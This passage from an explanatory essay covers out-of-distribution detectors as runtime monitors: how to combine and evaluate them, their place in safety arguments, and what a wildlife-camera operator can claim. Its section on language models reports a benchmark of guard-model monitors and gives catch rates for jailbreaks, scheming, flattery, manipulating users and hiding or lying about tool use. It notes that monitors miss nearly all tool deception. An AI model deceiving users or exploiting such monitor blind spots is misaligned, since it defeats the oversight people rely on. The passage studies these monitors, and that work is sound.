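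Combining detectors may also recover information missing from the last layer, if one of the scores uses a layer that still has it. Li and colleagues tested one combination, the sum of standardised Mahalanobis and MP scores. It helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores come from the end of the network, so the test provides little evidence about adding scores from earlier layers. The stored batch-normalisation statistics come from earlier layers, but in 2021 they were nearly useless or worse at detecting new classes.

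Combining detectors cannot separate inputs that are equally likely under both distributions, or recover information that every layer has discarded. No fixed set of weights is best for every shift, as the example with bell curves at 2 and −2 illustrates, so a combination can only spread the risk of choosing a poor detector.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An operator usually cares more about whether the network's answer is wrong than about whether the input is unfamiliar. Almansour and Tonguz's network classified 84% of its shifted aerial photographs correctly, while the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 in the 2021 study misclassified about 6% of its normal pictures. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that operators should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it removes. Its experiments show that good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety and don't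 show which monitor is best at catching errors.

Begon and Geurts measured both abilities on the same networks, using only pictures from the normal dataset for the error test. They call these training pictures in the supplement, but the networks make almost no errors on training pictures, so they probably mean test pictures. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50.

| Score | The network's errors | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
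|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 93.1 | 91.9 | 87.1 |
| ANG | 90.7 | 93.4 | 88.4 |
| T1000 | 89.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 |
| DSS-EXT | 53.5 | 97.7 | 66.8 |
| DMS | 29.8 | 80.3 | 34.2 |
| 1C-Sum | 89.4 | 97.8 | 88.9 |

DSS-EXT is among the best scores for detecting house numbers but is barely better than chance at detecting errors. 1C-Sum is better than MP at detecting both OOD sets but worse at detecting errors, so the better choice depends on what the operator wants to detect.

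When OOD inputs are very rare, most alarms for them are false, but catching a network's errors on normal inputs can still be worthwhile because those errors are often common enough to avoid this problem. Suppose the network classifies 10,000 normal pictures and gets 590 wrong. If the scores for correct and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, an MP threshold that flags 5% of the correct answers would catch about 400 of the wrong ones. Nearly half the flagged pictures would be real errors, and the error rate among the unflagged pictures would fall from 5.9% to 2.1%.

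Some false alarms in OOD tests are useful. When Begon and Geurts counted misclassified inputs as well as OOD inputs as targets for detection, MP's average AUROC with a ResNet-50 rose by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100. For 1C-Sum, the gains were 1.2 and 3.3 points.

This distinction also leads to the best reply to Li and colleagues, which is to use detectors for a different task. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* proposes using them to catch subtle covariate shifts that lower a network's accuracy, rather than new classes. It argues that a network's predictions can be reliable only if the training distribution covers the input, and that detectors measure this coverage. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, this use of detectors cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40% compared with a conventional system.

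The reply is persuasive that a detector with this job doesn't have to recognise every new class. It is less persuasive about the scores, because T1000's results on noise show that a data-free score can be a poor measure of coverage. Li and colleagues also point out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to covariate shift, so the predictions are a poor signal of it. Missing the shift does no harm if the answer stays correct. A shift that changes the answer without lowering the network's confidence is more dangerous, and a confidence score will miss it.

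In one of Li and colleagues' examples, many of the misses may have been harmless. They trained a language model on Multi-NLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. More than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, passed as normal, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the model's confident answers may have been correct.

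A detector can also help to estimate a network's accuracy. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses an event tree, a diagram of possible events and their probabilities, in which a detector's alarms supply the probability of shift. In a simple version, suppose the detector flags 5% of normal inputs and 60% of shifted ones, and it flags 16% of this week's inputs. The shifted share is then

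$$\frac{0.16-0.05}{0.60-0.05}=20\%.$$

If 20% of this week's inputs are shifted, and the network is 98% accurate on normal inputs and 84% accurate on shifted ones, its expected accuracy this week is 95.2%. An operator without data doesn't know these rates, so she can't use this calculation until she has labelled some inputs. On five benchmarks, the published method's accuracy estimates had average errors between 0.02 and 0.1.

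### A detector's place in a safety argument

A safety argument lists the ways a system could cause harm, what controls each one, and the evidence that the controls work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) works through such an argument for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The paper uses three monitors in sequence.

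| Monitor | What it checks in the landing study | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified limits for an approach | A specification and other sensors |
| OOD | Whether the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual ranges | Training images |
| Model scope | Whether the network's logits fall within ranges seen for correct detections | Training images with labels |

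The first two monitors run before the network, and the third examines what the network computes. Each can catch problems that the others miss. To test this, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to 2,212 test images while leaving the aircraft's recorded position unchanged. The operating-conditions monitor can't detect these corruptions because it checks only position and attitude.

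Dario and colleagues classify a monitor by what it examines. They call scores based on logits or features model-scope monitors, because an odd value could come from an unusual input or from the network misinterpreting its input. Almost all the data-free scores belong in this group. Only the IN- scores, which are computed from the image before it enters the network, would count as OOD monitors. Dario and colleagues recommend judging model-scope monitors by the errors they catch, which again favours MP over DSS-EXT.

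A monitor can be evaluated by its safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, none of which AUROC measures. Suppose the network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 70 of those along with 90 images that the network got right. The safety gain is the 70 rejected errors, the residual hazard is the 30 errors that remain, and the availability cost is the 90 rejected correct answers.

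An alarm makes a system safer only if there is a safe way to respond to it. An aircraft that rejects a runway detection needs another way to find the runway, or enough time to abandon the landing. A camera trap can queue the picture for a ranger.

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) discusses systems that pursue goals with little supervision, such as one that watches for hydrogen leaks during refuelling. An OOD alarm alone doesn't show whether an unusual input will cause a failure, because the system may adapt to it successfully. The paper therefore proposes a second monitoring layer that shows the system's internal operations to a human operator, who decides whether to trigger the fallback.

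A data-free detector falls short on the evidence needed to support safe deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled data tend to outperform others, but they need data that are complete, relevant and accurately labelled, with no OOD examples hidden among the normal ones. An operator who has never seen the training data can't show that they meet any of these requirements.

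She also can't claim a measured reduction in risk. Suppose ten in every million inputs would lead to harm. If a detector catches 37% of them and the fallback always works, the figure falls to 6.3. Without evidence for the 37%, a cautious estimate stays at ten, though the detector may still prevent some harm.

A monitor for operating conditions is easier to justify because its rules are explicit. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such monitors. An operator can add one without training data. For a wildlife camera, it could check the camera's exposure and tilt, and whether its location is within the region the network covers. These checks wouldn't recognise a new species in an approved location, but they would catch some faults that make pictures unreliable.

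### Monitoring language models

A similar approach could help catch harmful conversations with language models. Developers often use a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations, but it may miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark for testing whether OOD detectors can help.

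The guard models were trained on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested on those failures and on familiar ones. Two out-of-distribution detectors were added. One measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. The other measures perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. All the monitors used the Gemma 2 9B language model.

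| Kind of failure | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safety training) | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed software tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8 | 91.1 |
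| Average of all eight rows | 38.8 | 45.7 |

The average gain is 6.9 points, or 7.9 points without the familiar conversations. Nearly all of it comes from the first four kinds of failure, and the combined monitor still misses almost every case of tool deception and insecure code. But combining detectors was an efficient way to improve the monitor. In a separate test, the best combination using a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger.

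Every part of this combination needs data:

- The guard model learns from labelled safe and unsafe conversations.
- The Mahalanobis detector needs activations for safe training conversations, and the perplexity detector is a language model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on such conversations.
- They chose the detectors' weight in the sum using familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold using familiar safe ones.

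Another combination needs somewhat less data. Feng and colleagues asked a general instruction-following model, which had no specialised safety training, how certain it was about whether a conversation was acceptable. Adding this measure of certainty to the guard model raised average recall to 41.2%. An operator could ask an off-the-shelf model the same question but would still need data for the guard model, the weight and the threshold.

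The benchmark also shows that treating unfamiliar inputs as unsafe can cause many false alarms. The combined monitor flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. With only the Mahalanobis detector added to the guard model, the rate was 98.4%. Including 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the detector's data cut that rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. A very small sample can thus correct this problem once somebody has noticed it, but wouldn't prevent it in the next unfamiliar language.

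Some of the unsafe conversations had activations close to those of familiar ones. Feng and colleagues explain that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. The same mechanism limits detectors in both the cat–dog classifier and language models.

### What an operator can claim

The table applies these limits to the park service's wildlife camera, for an operator who can look at the stream of scores but starts with no labelled pictures from her own cameras.

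| Claim | Evidence it requires | Possible without labelled pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags a particular kind of noise or blank frame | A test on generated images | Yes |
| Rangers see the 200 highest-scoring pictures each day | A record of what the system sent them | Yes |
| The detector flags at most 5% of normal pictures | Enough scores from the stream, and a justified upper limit on the OOD share | Yes, if she can justify the limit |
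| Fewer than 1% of unflagged pictures have a wrong label | About 300 random unflagged pictures, all of which a ranger finds correctly labelled | No |
| The detector catches 90% of unknown species | Many labelled pictures of varied unknown species from similar cameras | No |
| Any picture without an alarm is familiar, or has the right label | No finite test could establish this | No |

The fourth claim is usually the most useful to work towards, because it concerns the network's mistakes directly and a ranger can check it without finding any OOD pictures first. It holds only for conditions like those in the sample, so the operator needs to repeat the check when the season changes or she installs new cameras. Until she has done the check once, she can use the detector to choose which pictures people look at first, but she shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to stop checking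 the rest.
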